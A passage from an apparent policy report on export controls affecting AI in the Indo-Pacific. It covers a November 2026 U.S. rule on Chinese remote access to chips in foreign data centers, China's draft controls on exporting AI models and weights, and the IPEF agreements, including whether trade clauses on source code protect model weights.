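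WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. The 2025 Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer in its middle group of countries import 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, more than twice the new threshold. But that allowance covered chips shipped to buyers outside D:5, while the new threshold applies to the computing power Chinese companies can use, whoever owns the chips.

Law firms appear to differ on whether operators must add up the computing power rented by unrelated Chinese companies. If two such companies each rent 400 H100s in the same building, neither crosses the threshold alone, but together they do. WilmerHale reads the rule as counting their combined access, which fits its use of the plural "companies". The law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the trigger in terms of a single company and advises operators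 to track computing power by customer group. Operators would be safer tracking both the combined total and the total for each customer group.

BIS also adds up computing power across linked data centers, which are separate sites that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole". A network connection is enough to link sites, so an operator cannot avoid the control by putting 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Jakarta for the same training run. A Chinese company could perhaps rent 700 H100s from each of two unconnected operators, but joining them to train one model might turn them into linked data centers.

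### What sellers must find out

The rule makes a seller responsible for knowing its customer's customers. If an American server maker wants to ship 2,000 B300s to a data center in Osaka, BIS expects it to obtain the results of the data center's customer checks, including whether any customer is directly or indirectly owned or controlled by people or companies in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS asks about control as well as headquarters because a Chinese company could otherwise rent the chips through a subsidiary based elsewhere.

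If the Osaka operator can't or won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use. The seller must resolve the doubt before shipping. An operator that has promised its customers confidentiality may have to break that promise to keep its supply of chips.

The check extends beyond the data center's direct customers. According to BIS's introduction to the rule, which Holland & Knight quotes, the control also covers customers from other countries that train models for a company from a D:5 country or provide models to one. A Singaporean start-up that rents 1,000 H100s to train a model for a Chinese carmaker would trigger it. The words "providing SI models" seem to cover a French developer that runs its own model on rented chips and sells access to a Chinese bank. It is less clear whether publishing weights for anyone to download counts as providing models to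 Chinese companies. This is the closest the rule comes to controlling models, but the license is still for the chips.

A license may also become necessary after delivery. If the Osaka data center had no Chinese customers when the servers arrived but signs a large one a year later, BIS treats the change as a transfer within Japan, and the operator needs a license. This applies even if the operator had no part in the original export, and WilmerHale notes that American operators are not exempt. A seller that ships without a license must notify the buyer of the restriction and keep a record of the notice.

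### Data centers that already have Chinese customers

Operators that were already providing Chinese companies with this much computing power have 90 days to obtain a license if they want to continue. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) puts the deadline at 17 February 2027. Operators must have the license by then, so even one that applies promptly could miss the deadline if BIS is slow. Operators that miss the deadline face future export restrictions. WilmerHale observes that BIS does not identify the prohibition these licenses would lift.

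BIS also announced an interpretation of the 2023 control under which some operators and their suppliers may already be in breach. It maintains that chips have always been "for" a Chinese company if that company is the main remote user of a data center, with more than 50 percent of its total computing power. BIS says companies that exported chips for such users without a license "should submit a voluntary self disclosure". These hypothetical cases show how the two controls cover different arrangements.

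| Data center | H100s rented to one Chinese company | Share of computing power | Aggregate TPP | License needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 H100s | 300 | 75% | 4.7 million | Yes, under the 2023 control as BIS now reads it |
| 10,000 H100s | 1,000 | 10% | 15.8 million | Yes, under the new control |
| 10,000 H100s | 500 | 5% | 7.9 million | No |
| Two linked sites, 5,000 H100s each | 400 at each | 8% | 12.7 million | Yes, under the new control |

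Companies had some reason to be surprised, because BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed the 2023 license requirement but did not mention renting. The bureau also told bona fide data center operators that the guidance did not require them to stop using their chips "until further notice".

Under one exclusion, a data center may provide any amount of computing power to a Chinese company for a commercial recommender system, which ranks or suggests products or content, as online shops and social media apps do. The supplier must report the customer's name, the aggregate TPP and the checks it made. The system must do nothing else and cannot generate new text, images or software or incorporate a model that does. A Chinese video app could use rented chips to choose the next clip but not to write its captions.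 Katten found an apparent contradiction in the rule, because BIS's introduction suggests that operators serving recommender systems will need a license after 90 days, but the exclusion has no such limit. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exclusion is available before relying on it.

### The five countries that need licenses for every customer

A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. It applies to even a single chip, whatever the buyer plans to do with it. About 40 countries were already subject to such a requirement, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The Diffusion Rule had rewritten the text of the earlier requirements for those countries, and the new rule also restored them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final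 Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

BIS cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sold to a buyer in one of the five countries are more likely than usual to end up with someone the United States would have refused. The import figures from Southeast Asia give this some support, but they do not distinguish smuggled chips from chips that stayed in a data center and served Chinese customers remotely, and they do not explain why Brazil is on the list. In reviewing applications, BIS will consider how well the country enforces its own export controls and how much it cooperates with BIS on enforcement. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

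Buyers headquartered in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, are exempt as long as the exporter files monthly reports. Each report is due on the first business day of the following month, so a shipment on 10 December 2026 must appear in a report by 4 January 2027. According to the National Law Review, reports must include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any other end users, the control list number, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

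Microsoft could therefore equip a data center in Johor without a license, while a Malaysian competitor there would need one even for a single server. This gives American cloud companies an advantage in all five countries. They are still subject to the control on renting, so Microsoft would need a license to provide a Chinese company with 758 H100s in Johor.

The rule also puts pressure on governments. BIS will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and has listed possible consequences, including import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status in the U.S. export control system. Trade agreements have not protected the countries that signed them. Malaysia is on the list of five even though its October 2025 agreement with Washington includes commitments on export controls. Cambodia signed an agreement the same month but is still in Country Group D:5, so the rule treats a Cambodian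 company like a Chinese one.

### Reactions to the rule

China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the day after BIS released the text. *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, quotes a spokesperson who accused Washington of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. The warning came days before a meeting between Presidents Xi and Trump (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026). The Foreign Ministry called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. The phrase is polemical, but the rule does regulate dealings between a Malaysian company and a Chinese one in Malaysia, on the ground that the chips are subject to U.S. law.

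Malaysia had already begun to tighten its oversight of data centers. The week before the rule, its trade minister announced that they would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. The disclosures could improve Malaysia's standing with BIS, which considers a country's enforcement when it reviews license applications.

The debate in Washington was as much about the Commerce Department's record as about the rule. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a data center company based in Singapore. U.S. officials reportedly believed she was a Chinese intelligence asset, a report that China rejects. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied its directors.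 Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer and already faced allegations of helping supply restricted chips to China. On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List.

Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, argued that the controversy around Huang drove the rule, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule, saying it closed loopholes China had used for years. Politico reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed the rule through, which fits BIS's statement about who wrote it.

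The department had treated sales very differently. Licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on the day the rule took effect show that by 11 May the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 to Tencent and 75,000 to Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Lau and colleagues add that Nvidia will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

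For most other companies, the immediate task is paperwork. Katten advises data center owners to ban prohibited use and resale in their contracts. It also recommends that lenders add export control checks to their loan reviews, since a data center that loses its supply of chips may not be able to repay.

### Does BIS have this power?

BIS had told cloud companies in advisory opinions that renting out computing capacity is a service outside the EAR. WilmerHale points out that the bureau also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that Congress described as expanding BIS's power to restrict remote access to AI chips and other technology. BIS now describes the rule as a "logical extension" of existing controls.

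BIS's legal authority is strongest when a chip leaves the United States. ECRA gives it authority over exports of goods, and it has long attached conditions to how buyers use them. A license requirement for chips bound for a data center with large Chinese customers is another such condition. The rule does not depend on treating remote access as an export, which the June order on Anthropic's models arguably did. The earlier advice to cloud companies concerned the service, so it does not prevent BIS from controlling the hardware.

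The case is weaker for chips that are already abroad. When the Osaka operator signs a Chinese customer, its servers stay in the same building. BIS calls this a transfer within the country, which the EAR define to include a change in an item's end use. But if every new cloud customer can change a chip's end use, BIS can regulate the cloud service by regulating the hardware. Its earlier advice appeared to rule this out, and the bill would have authorized it.

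BIS's reading of the 2023 control is the hardest to defend. The phrase "for an entity" can mean what BIS says it means, but the control contains no 50 percent test, and BIS itself had advised companies that the regulations did not cover computing capacity. National Law Review mocks the idea that the ban existed all along without anyone seeing it. If BIS penalized a company for a 2024 rental, the company could argue that it had no fair warning, a constitutional argument that ECRA leaves open. Asking for voluntary disclosures lets BIS learn about old arrangements without having to test its reading in court.

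The bill's history is inconclusive. An agency may support legislation to remove doubt about a power it thinks it has, and judges are wary of drawing conclusions from bills that Congress did not pass. A challenger would also face limited court review under ECRA. The companies with the strongest grievance are foreign data center operators, most of which need BIS's goodwill to buy their next chips.

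### Proposals in Congress

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, according to Li (2026), *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. The Senate has not passed the bill, which will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

Congress could also add chip restrictions to the annual defense bill. Lawmakers have circulated revised text from four chip bills that could be attached: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the BLADE Act. Lau and colleagues report that Speaker Mike Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both support adding chip restrictions. As of 1 December the provisions were still proposals.

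The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed at least one of them, the Chip Security Act, in March because it would require on-chip security mechanisms that SIA (2026) called "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and have promised to investigate the administration's chip export decisions, so Congress will probably return to the subject in January whatever happens to the defense bill.

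The updated AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict renting the most, permanently banning both the sale of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. BIS's rule, by contrast, allows case-by-case licenses and any amount of computing power below 12,000,000 TPP. The act would also settle the dispute over whether Congress has authorized controls on remote access to the most advanced chips.

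## China's draft controls on its own AI models

A month before BIS took model weights off the U.S. control list, China proposed adding them to its own. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, which would add 40 technologies to the national catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biotechnology. The public could comment until 15 November. The ministries had not published a final version by early December, but exporters already have to register before sending any of the 40 technologies abroad.

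The catalogue dates from 2001. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, recent additions mostly covered the processing of rare earths, magnets and battery materials, fields in which other countries depend on Chinese producers. CSET's translation, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), interprets the July 2025 battery entries as a sign that China was confident of leading the world in those technologies.

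The AI entries follow months of private talks between officials and companies. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026) reports that officials had been meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu since June, and that the options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models in China. The trade publication Capacity, citing the Financial Times, reported that regulators wanted to stop Western buyers from acquiring leading Chinese start-ups and had discussed limiting foreign downloads of weights. The draft is much milder than a ban on downloads.

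### Prohibited and restricted technologies

Nobody may export a prohibited technology, and exporters need a license for a restricted one. Technologies outside the catalogue can be exported freely once the exporter registers the contract, as the Ministry of Commerce explained at the last revision (商务部, 2025). The draft would prohibit 14 technologies and restrict 26. For AI, it would prohibit 6 and restrict 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm JT&N.

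The prohibited AI items mostly concern sensitive data or dangerous uses. They include models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, and AI that writes and mutates malicious code. They also include AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) built for critical infrastructure, defense or core government systems. The restricted items include the most advanced general models and AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities. ChinaTalk also found entries on detecting AI-generated content and on China's minority languages.

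### Which models need a license

Press reports differ on how the tests for a restricted model fit together. In The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the draft covers models trained on "important data" that also have at least two trillion weights or a top-ten ranking. On that account, a giant model trained only on public web pages would escape. JT&N, working from the Chinese annex, treats the tests as alternatives, and so does ChinaTalk. A model needs to meet only one of them:

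- Its training took 10²⁶ operations or more.
- It has two trillion weights or more.
- It ranks among the world's top ten in public evaluations.
- Its developer trained it on important data, which Chinese regulators define broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety.

The second reading, that a model needs a license if it meets either test, is much better supported. JT&N points out that the draft's exclusions for important data apply only to the important-data test, so a model that qualifies for an exclusion can still need a license because of its size. If a model needed a license only when it met both tests, an exclusion from one would be enough to exempt it.

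No model currently meets the first test. The largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold, according to estimates from the research group Epoch AI, cited by ChinaTalk. Four models released by late October meet the test for weights: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8.

The two tests give such different results because many large Chinese models use mixture of experts, which activates only a small part of the network for each token. The name of one Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, indicates 2.4 trillion weights, of which 95 billion are active at a time. BIS's formula counts six operations per active weight per token. If Alibaba trained the model on 30 trillion tokens, training would take 6 × (9.5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³), or about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. With every weight active, the same training would take 4.3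 × 10²⁶. A test based on compute alone would therefore miss the largest models that Chinese developers can build with their limited chips.

ChinaTalk notes that a developer could stay under the second threshold by stopping at 1.9 trillion weights. Alibaba, however, announced plans in September for models with 5 to 10 trillion weights.

The ranking test is the vaguest. The draft mentions overall performance, specialized abilities, worldwide usage, safety and training efficiency, and allows other measures. It names no ranking body, and existing leaderboards often disagree. Chinese models handle most of the text on OpenRouter, so a cheap and popular model could qualify on usage without being especially capable. A developer can tell before training whether a model will meet a threshold for operations or weights, but it cannot know the model's future ranking. A model might enter a top ten after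 its developer has agreed to license it abroad.

The important-data test has two exclusions. One covers publicly available data that anyone can lawfully obtain. The other applies if important data make up no more than 0.1 percent of the training data, which would be 20 billion tokens out of 20 trillion if the ministries count by token. The developer must also show that the data did not substantially improve research abilities in the field's core technologies, that it has taken safety measures, and that the model does not reproduce the data in its answers.

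### Registration before the rules are final

The registration requirement took effect on 16 October and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It also covers exports that had begun but were not complete by that date. Exporters must decide for themselves whether the draft covers their technology, then tell the ministry the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. JT&N stresses that registration is separate from licensing, and that the proposed bans and license requirements are not yet in force. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision in which the ministries required registration while still consulting on a draft.

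An exporter must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, for example by selling a patent, or licenses someone abroad to use listed technology held in China. Registration also applies when a foreign party becomes the owner or actual controller of such technology. The ministry can require registration in other cases by issuing a notice. This power resembles BIS's use of is-informed letters, although the ministry's notice can require only registration.

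ChinaTalk connects the rule on foreign owners to Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but the companies had to reverse the deal after a Chinese security review. Once the catalogue is final, the ministry could stop a similar sale by refusing an export license. A company that had already moved its technology out of China might argue that the rule no longer applied, but moving it could itself have been an export.

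Registration may last for some time. The ministries consulted on the previous revision in January 2025 and finished it that July, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* (2025). The revision before that ran from December 2022 to December 2023. At a similar pace, the AI entries would become final between April and October 2027.

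The final controls could also be narrower than the draft. The ministries cut the 2023 catalogue from 164 entries to 134 and narrowed several new entries on advanced technology after hearing from industry, according to *因时而变* by 段, 鲁 and colleagues (2024) at the Chinese law firm Han Kun.

### Why access over a network is left out

The ministry explained its approach in answers to reporters, which the Chinese technology news site IT之家 published in full in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves out of China. A customer who sends a question to a model and reads the answer does not receive the weights or source code, so no such transfer takes place.

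This table applies the ministry's answers to a single model that meets one of the tests.

| What the Chinese developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Answers a customer in Manila through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| Installs a lightweight version on phones in Thailand | Outside the controls, but the ministry has not defined "lightweight" in detail |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers in Singapore | Export, with automatic licensing available |
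| Gives a bank in Jakarta the weights to run itself | Export that needs an ordinary license |
| Posts the weights on a public website for the first time | Export, with automatic licensing available |

The exemption also suits Chinese companies that sell AI services abroad, and the ministry says it supports such business. The exemption does not cover everything that passes through an API. JT&N warns that a company would still need to check the rules if it also sends customers model files or controlled technical documents.

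### What happens to open weights

Announcement 48 excludes technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, so weights that a company posted last year remain exempt from the controls. For new releases, the ministry promises automatic licenses and, in most cases, clearance as soon as the developer files.

The ministry presents this as support for open-source AI. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, whom Shivam cites, is less sure what immediate clearance will mean in practice. He expects new compliance work could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and global cloud companies. ChinaTalk sees an incentive for developers to publish large models before the rules are final, because the rules will not cover weights already published.

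If the ministry keeps its promise, the burden will be small, like that of the emails American developers must send before publishing some encryption software. But the ministry would still learn of every covered release in advance, and it could delay one without changing the catalogue. Amazon, by contrast, did not have to notify BIS before it posted Ergo. The most important detail in the final text will be whether officials can refuse an automatic license.

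It is less clear whether a developer must now register before publishing covered weights, though a cautious one would. An open license lets people abroad use technology from China, which fits the second kind of registrable act. The form also has a question about exports without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases.

Publishing part of a model's technology frees only that part from the ordinary license requirement. For large and highly ranked models, the requirement covers "core technology", which includes checkpoints saved during training, source code, architecture designs and methods for training models and running them faster. Most Chinese developers post their weights and describe their architectures but keep their training code and data private. Moonshot could post a model's weights under an automatic license and still need an ordinary one to send the training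 code to a partner in Tokyo.

The ministry says the draft is meant to keep AI under human control and dangerous tools away from non-state actors and malicious entities. That explains the ban on exporting malicious-code generators, but not why anyone may download a two-trillion-weight model after a quick filing. ChinaTalk groups the entries on large models with those that protect intellectual property, and the rules fit that purpose better. They let Chinese models spread while making it harder for foreigners to buy the companies or know-how behind them.

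The ministry calls the revision routine and says it targets no country. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes Chinese experts who consider it a normal step for a country that now exports technology as well as importing it. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told The Straits Times that the revision went beyond routine maintenance because Beijing had chosen industries where its lead is growing.

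### The Chinese draft and the withdrawn U.S. entry

Chinese officials had access to a partial translation of the American text, *人工智能扩散框架* (2025), which the government-linked think tank 赛迪智库 published in May 2025, hoping it would help government departments. The ministry says it took account of international practice. The draft's compute threshold is the same as in ECCN 4E091, but the rest of the draft differs in several ways.

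| | U.S. entry 4E091 | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁶ operations, rising when someone published a stronger model | Any one of 10²⁶ operations, two trillion weights, a top-ten ranking or training on important data |
| Technology covered | Weights | Weights, checkpoints, source code, architecture and methods |
| Published weights | Outside the entry; no license to publish | Outside once published; automatic license for a new release |
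| Remote access | No new limits | Outside the controls |
| Models trained abroad | Covered if trained on chips subject to U.S. controls | Covered if technology leaves China |
| Favored recipients | Companies from 18 partner countries | Members of a Chinese-backed AI organization |
| Who decides | BIS | China's commerce authorities, with science officials |

The two controls would cover different models even though they share a number. An unpublished Chinese model with 2.4 trillion weights and 2 × 10²⁵ training operations would need a Chinese license, but it would have been far below the American threshold. Wren, the hypothetical closed model discussed earlier, fell outside the U.S. entry because someone had published a stronger model. It would still meet China's compute test, which does not adjust automatically. The ministries promise to remove outdated technology from the catalogue, but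 they will decide when to do so.

The American entry applied more widely abroad because it was based on the chips used in training. The Chinese draft applies only to transfers out of China, so it may not cover a model that a Chinese company trains and keeps in a Malaysian data center. Any code that the company's engineers sent from Beijing could still count as an export. BIS's November rule on renting chips makes it harder for Chinese companies to train models abroad.

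Under the U.S. entry, BIS in Washington would have decided applications, and it had published when it would presume approval or denial. Under China's general rules on technology exports, companies apply to provincial commerce departments, which consult science officials on the technology and have 30 working days to decide. In both systems, the exporter first judges whether a model is controlled, which is easier with a count of weights than with a top-ten ranking.

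Neither the U.S. nor the Chinese government treated ordinary use of a model as an export when it wrote general rules. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models is the exception, because it restricted foreigners' access to them. If China's draft became final unchanged, a customer in Hanoi could use Qwen 3.8 Max online without a Chinese license, whatever the model's ranking.

### Users in the Indo-Pacific

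AI projects in the region already use Chinese open-weight models. Singapore's SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, switched to Alibaba's Qwen3 as its base, according to National Law Review. Shivam describes Indian companies that build on DeepSeek and Alibaba models. South Korea, by contrast, reportedly dropped the internet company Naver from its national model program because Naver had used components trained by others.

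The available figures on use are worldwide. By mid-2026 people had downloaded Qwen models more than a billion times, and downloads of DeepSeek models had grown by nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025.

SEA-LION's developers can keep adapting the Qwen3 weights whatever the ministries decide. Many other users run small models, which would need a license only if they met the ranking or data test. The main risk for these users is that an expected new version arrives late or stays private. They can reduce this risk by keeping their own copies of the weights and testing a replacement model from another country, such as Amazon's Ergo.

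The draft controls would do more harm to companies that want unpublished models. A hospital group in India might ask a Chinese developer to install a private version of a covered model on the hospital group's servers so that patient records stay in the country. The developer would need an ordinary license to do this. It would not need one to offer the same model through an API, but the hospital group would then have to send the records to the developer's servers.

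China may also treat governments differently from one another. The ministry has promised more help with exports for AI training, technology sharing and joint rule-making among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed in 2025. It has not said what that help will be. Joining could therefore affect how easily a Southeast Asian country's companies get Chinese technology, much as a place on the American partner list would have affected their access to American chips and weights.

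## The Indo-Pacific Economic Framework and its digital trade talks

President Biden launched IPEF, the United States' own economic group in the region, in Tokyo on 23 May 2022, less than five months before the first chip controls. IPEF covers semiconductors, but none of the four agreements its members have brought into force sets a rule for exporting AI models or their weights. Talks on the digital trade chapter, which would have come closest to covering AI, collapsed in late 2023.

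### A trade initiative without tariff cuts

IPEF replaced a more ambitious plan, the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a conventional trade agreement with tariff cuts that the Obama administration had negotiated with eleven other countries. President Trump withdrew the United States in January 2017, before Congress had voted on the agreement. The other eleven countries suspended some of the clauses the United States had insisted on and signed the rest as the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP).

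Biden did not rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership. Stephen Olson, a trade specialist, explains in Fulcrum's *Should Southeast Asia Try to Pick Up the Pieces On IPEF?* that the administration left market access out of IPEF because it feared exposing American workers to more competition from imports. The administration also had a legal reason to avoid tariff cuts. Congress sets tariffs, and the law that gave trade deals a fast vote without amendments had expired in 2021. Without tariff cuts, the administration could join the agreements without asking Congress.

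The partners most wanted tariff cuts and access to American buyers. Olson thinks the seven Southeast Asian members joined anyway largely for geopolitical reasons. China was already the leading trade partner for most of the region, and these members wanted the United States in the region as a counterweight.

The thirteen partners are Australia, Brunei, Fiji, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. With the United States, they produce about 40 percent of the world's economic output. The United States did not invite Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, although more than 200 members of Congress had asked for its inclusion. The Netherlands, which makes the machines needed to print those chips, was not a member either. Without them, the group would have been a poor forum for coordinating chip controls, even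 if its members had wanted one.

IPEF has four pillars, and members could choose which to join. India stayed out of the trade pillar, partly because of concerns about digital rules. A separate overarching agreement set up a ministerial council to oversee the framework.

| Part | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | Digital trade, labor, environment, agriculture, customs procedures | No agreement |
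| Supply chains | Preventing and handling shortages | In force since 24 February 2024 |
| Clean economy | Clean energy and climate technology | In force since 11 October 2024 |
| Fair economy | Corruption and tax | In force since 12 October 2024 |
| Overarching agreement | Running the framework | In force since 11 October 2024 |

The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the three October dates. Each agreement took effect once five members had ratified it, and only for members that had ratified it. The Supply Chain Agreement began with the United States, Japan, Fiji, India and Singapore, according to The Japan Times. When Indonesia accepted it in November 2024, only the Philippines, Vietnam and Brunei had not, according to Inside Trade's *Indo-Pacific Economic Framework news* (2025).

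### How the Supply Chain Agreement works

Most commitments in the supply chain agreement are soft. In the *Indo-Pacific Economic Framework for Prosperity Agreement Relating to Supply Chain Resilience*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, members usually "intend" to do something or promise it "to the extent possible". The binding duties mainly concern the agreement's new bodies, according to *Chapter 4* of a report by the Australian Parliament's treaties committee. Members must also tell each other which industries and goods they consider critical, and report every year on what they have done.

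The Supply Chain Council tries to prevent shortages. If at least three members have named the same industry as critical, the Council can form a team to write an action plan for it. Members choose whether to take part, and the team has a year to agree. If it doesn't agree in time, its chair submits a provisional plan that notes the disagreements. A plan can recommend new suppliers, joint financing or better ports, but nobody has to follow it.

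The Crisis Response Network handles shortages once they occur. Suppose a fire closed a Japanese factory that makes chips for cars. Japan could call an emergency meeting, which should take place within 15 days, and would tell the other members what caused the shortage, how long it would probably last and what help it wanted. The other members have committed to supporting Japan as far as possible, for instance by finding other suppliers, buying jointly or speeding up export paperwork, but they could decide that little was possible.

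The Labor Rights Advisory Board brings together officials, unions and employers from every member country. It writes reports on labor conditions in particular industries, and its government members oversee a complaints process. For example, a worker could complain to the U.S. government that a chip-packaging plant in Penang had fired union organizers. If the complaint is well supported and likely to affect supply chains, the U.S. government has 30 days to pass it to Malaysia without naming the worker. Malaysia has 60 days to review it and report back, and the two governments have another 60 to settle it. If they fail, the case can go on a public list that names the countries, the industry and the labor right at issue, but not the plant.

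A member that thinks another has broken the agreement can ask for consultations. There are no panels to rule on disputes and no penalties.

### What IPEF did on semiconductors

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo presented the crisis network as a response to the pandemic, saying it would have helped when chip shortages stopped American car production (Dawn, *IPEF reaches deal on supply chain resilience*, 2023). Car plants mostly ran short of ordinary chips, which the export controls on advanced AI chips do not cover. IPEF was supposed to prevent chip shortages at friendly factories, while BIS was trying to limit Chinese buyers' access to the most advanced chips.

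The Council met in person for the first time on 12 September 2024 in Washington, with the United States as chair. It formed teams on semiconductors, chemicals, and critical minerals for batteries, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and IPEF Partners Hold First In-Person Meetings*. A healthcare team followed. On 13 September, the crisis network, chaired by South Korea, practiced its response to a shortage of certain chemicals.

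The year allotted to the semiconductor team ended in September 2025. Under the agreement, its plan stays confidential unless the members decide to release it, so outsiders have no good way to judge the work. The plan would only have contained recommendations, and Trump, who had vowed to end IPEF, returned to office four months after the team was formed.

### AI and export controls in the agreements

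The Supply Chain Agreement does not mention artificial intelligence, software, model weights or export controls. Its digital provisions cover data exchange between freight companies and help in dealing with cyberattacks on critical industries. Its export provisions aim to speed up exports, with customs forms in English and quicker procedures during a shortage. The clean economy agreement deals with energy and climate, and the fair economy agreement deals with corruption and tax.

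Model weights also fit poorly within the agreement's definitions. The "key goods" that members can name as critical are materials, articles or commodities. Services count only if they are directly related to producing or moving goods in a critical industry. A Japanese carmaker's use of Claude Fable 5 to schedule parts deliveries might have qualified when the June 2026 order cut off the company's access. Japan could then have asked for an emergency meeting, but the order lasted eighteen days and the meeting could have taken fifteen days to arrange.

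Some general promises could apply to export controls on chips. Members have committed to minimizing unnecessary trade barriers that affect supply chains and to letting each other comment on proposed regulations that are likely to have a significant effect. BIS's November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad is an obvious case where these promises could apply, because it also restricts sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, all parties to the agreement, and BIS issued it without first asking for comments.

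Malaysia's complaint would still be weak. The promise on comments applies only as far as is practicable and consistent with domestic law, and U.S. law lets BIS skip the comment step. The agreement also allows any measure that a government "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, so the government that takes the measure decides whether it is necessary. Malaysia could ask for consultations, and Washington would have to answer promptly in writing.

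### What source code clauses forbid

According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *No agreement on trade as IPEF countries conclude other talks*, the administration wanted enforceable commitments on the digital economy when it announced IPEF. The draft digital trade chapter is not public, so the best guide to what American negotiators might have sought is what they had already obtained from Mexico, Canada and Japan.

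Article 19.16 of the U.S.-Mexico-Canada Agreement, in force since July 2020, restricts governments from demanding software companies' source code. Canada, for example, may not require an American company to hand over source code as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using its software in Canada. The same protection covers an algorithm "expressed in that source code", and the agreement defines an algorithm as a defined sequence of steps taken to solve a problem or obtain a result. American companies wanted such clauses because they feared that foreign governments would pass their code to local competitors.

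An exception in the article lets regulators and courts require a company to preserve its code and make it available for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, with safeguards against leaks. Article 17 of the 2019 U.S.-Japan digital trade agreement contains nearly the same ban and exception.

The CPTPP's version is narrower. It covers only mass-market software, leaves out software for critical infrastructure and does not mention algorithms. Seven IPEF partners belong to the CPTPP. An IPEF clause on the American model could have extended the broader protection to as many as eleven more countries, all the partners except Japan, which had already accepted it, and India, which was outside the trade pillar.

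### Are weights source code?

A model with only two weights might have source code that tells the computer to multiply an input by *w* and then add *b*, and a separate file that gives the values, say *w* = 0.37 and *b* = −1.2. The code expresses the sequence of steps but does not contain the values, so a government that asked for the file would be asking for neither the source code nor an algorithm expressed in it. A large language model works the same way, with a trillion numbers in the file instead of two.

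Read literally, the clauses protect the code that trains and runs a model but not its weights. BIS's classification supports this reading, because the clauses apply only to software and BIS classified weights as technology rather than software when it created ECCN 4E091.

The agreements are better read as excluding model weights, because they protect only algorithms expressed in source code, and weights are a file of numbers that nobody wrote. A developer could argue that the weights are part of the algorithm, since its steps are useless without them. Weights are also usually worth far more to a competitor than the code around them, and negotiators who wanted to protect trade secrets would presumably have protected weights too, had they thought of them. But a dispute panel would have to go beyond the agreements' wording to cover them. A programmer could blur the line by typing the weights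 into the source code, though this is impractical for a model with a trillion of them.

### Could such a clause hinder a safety regulator?

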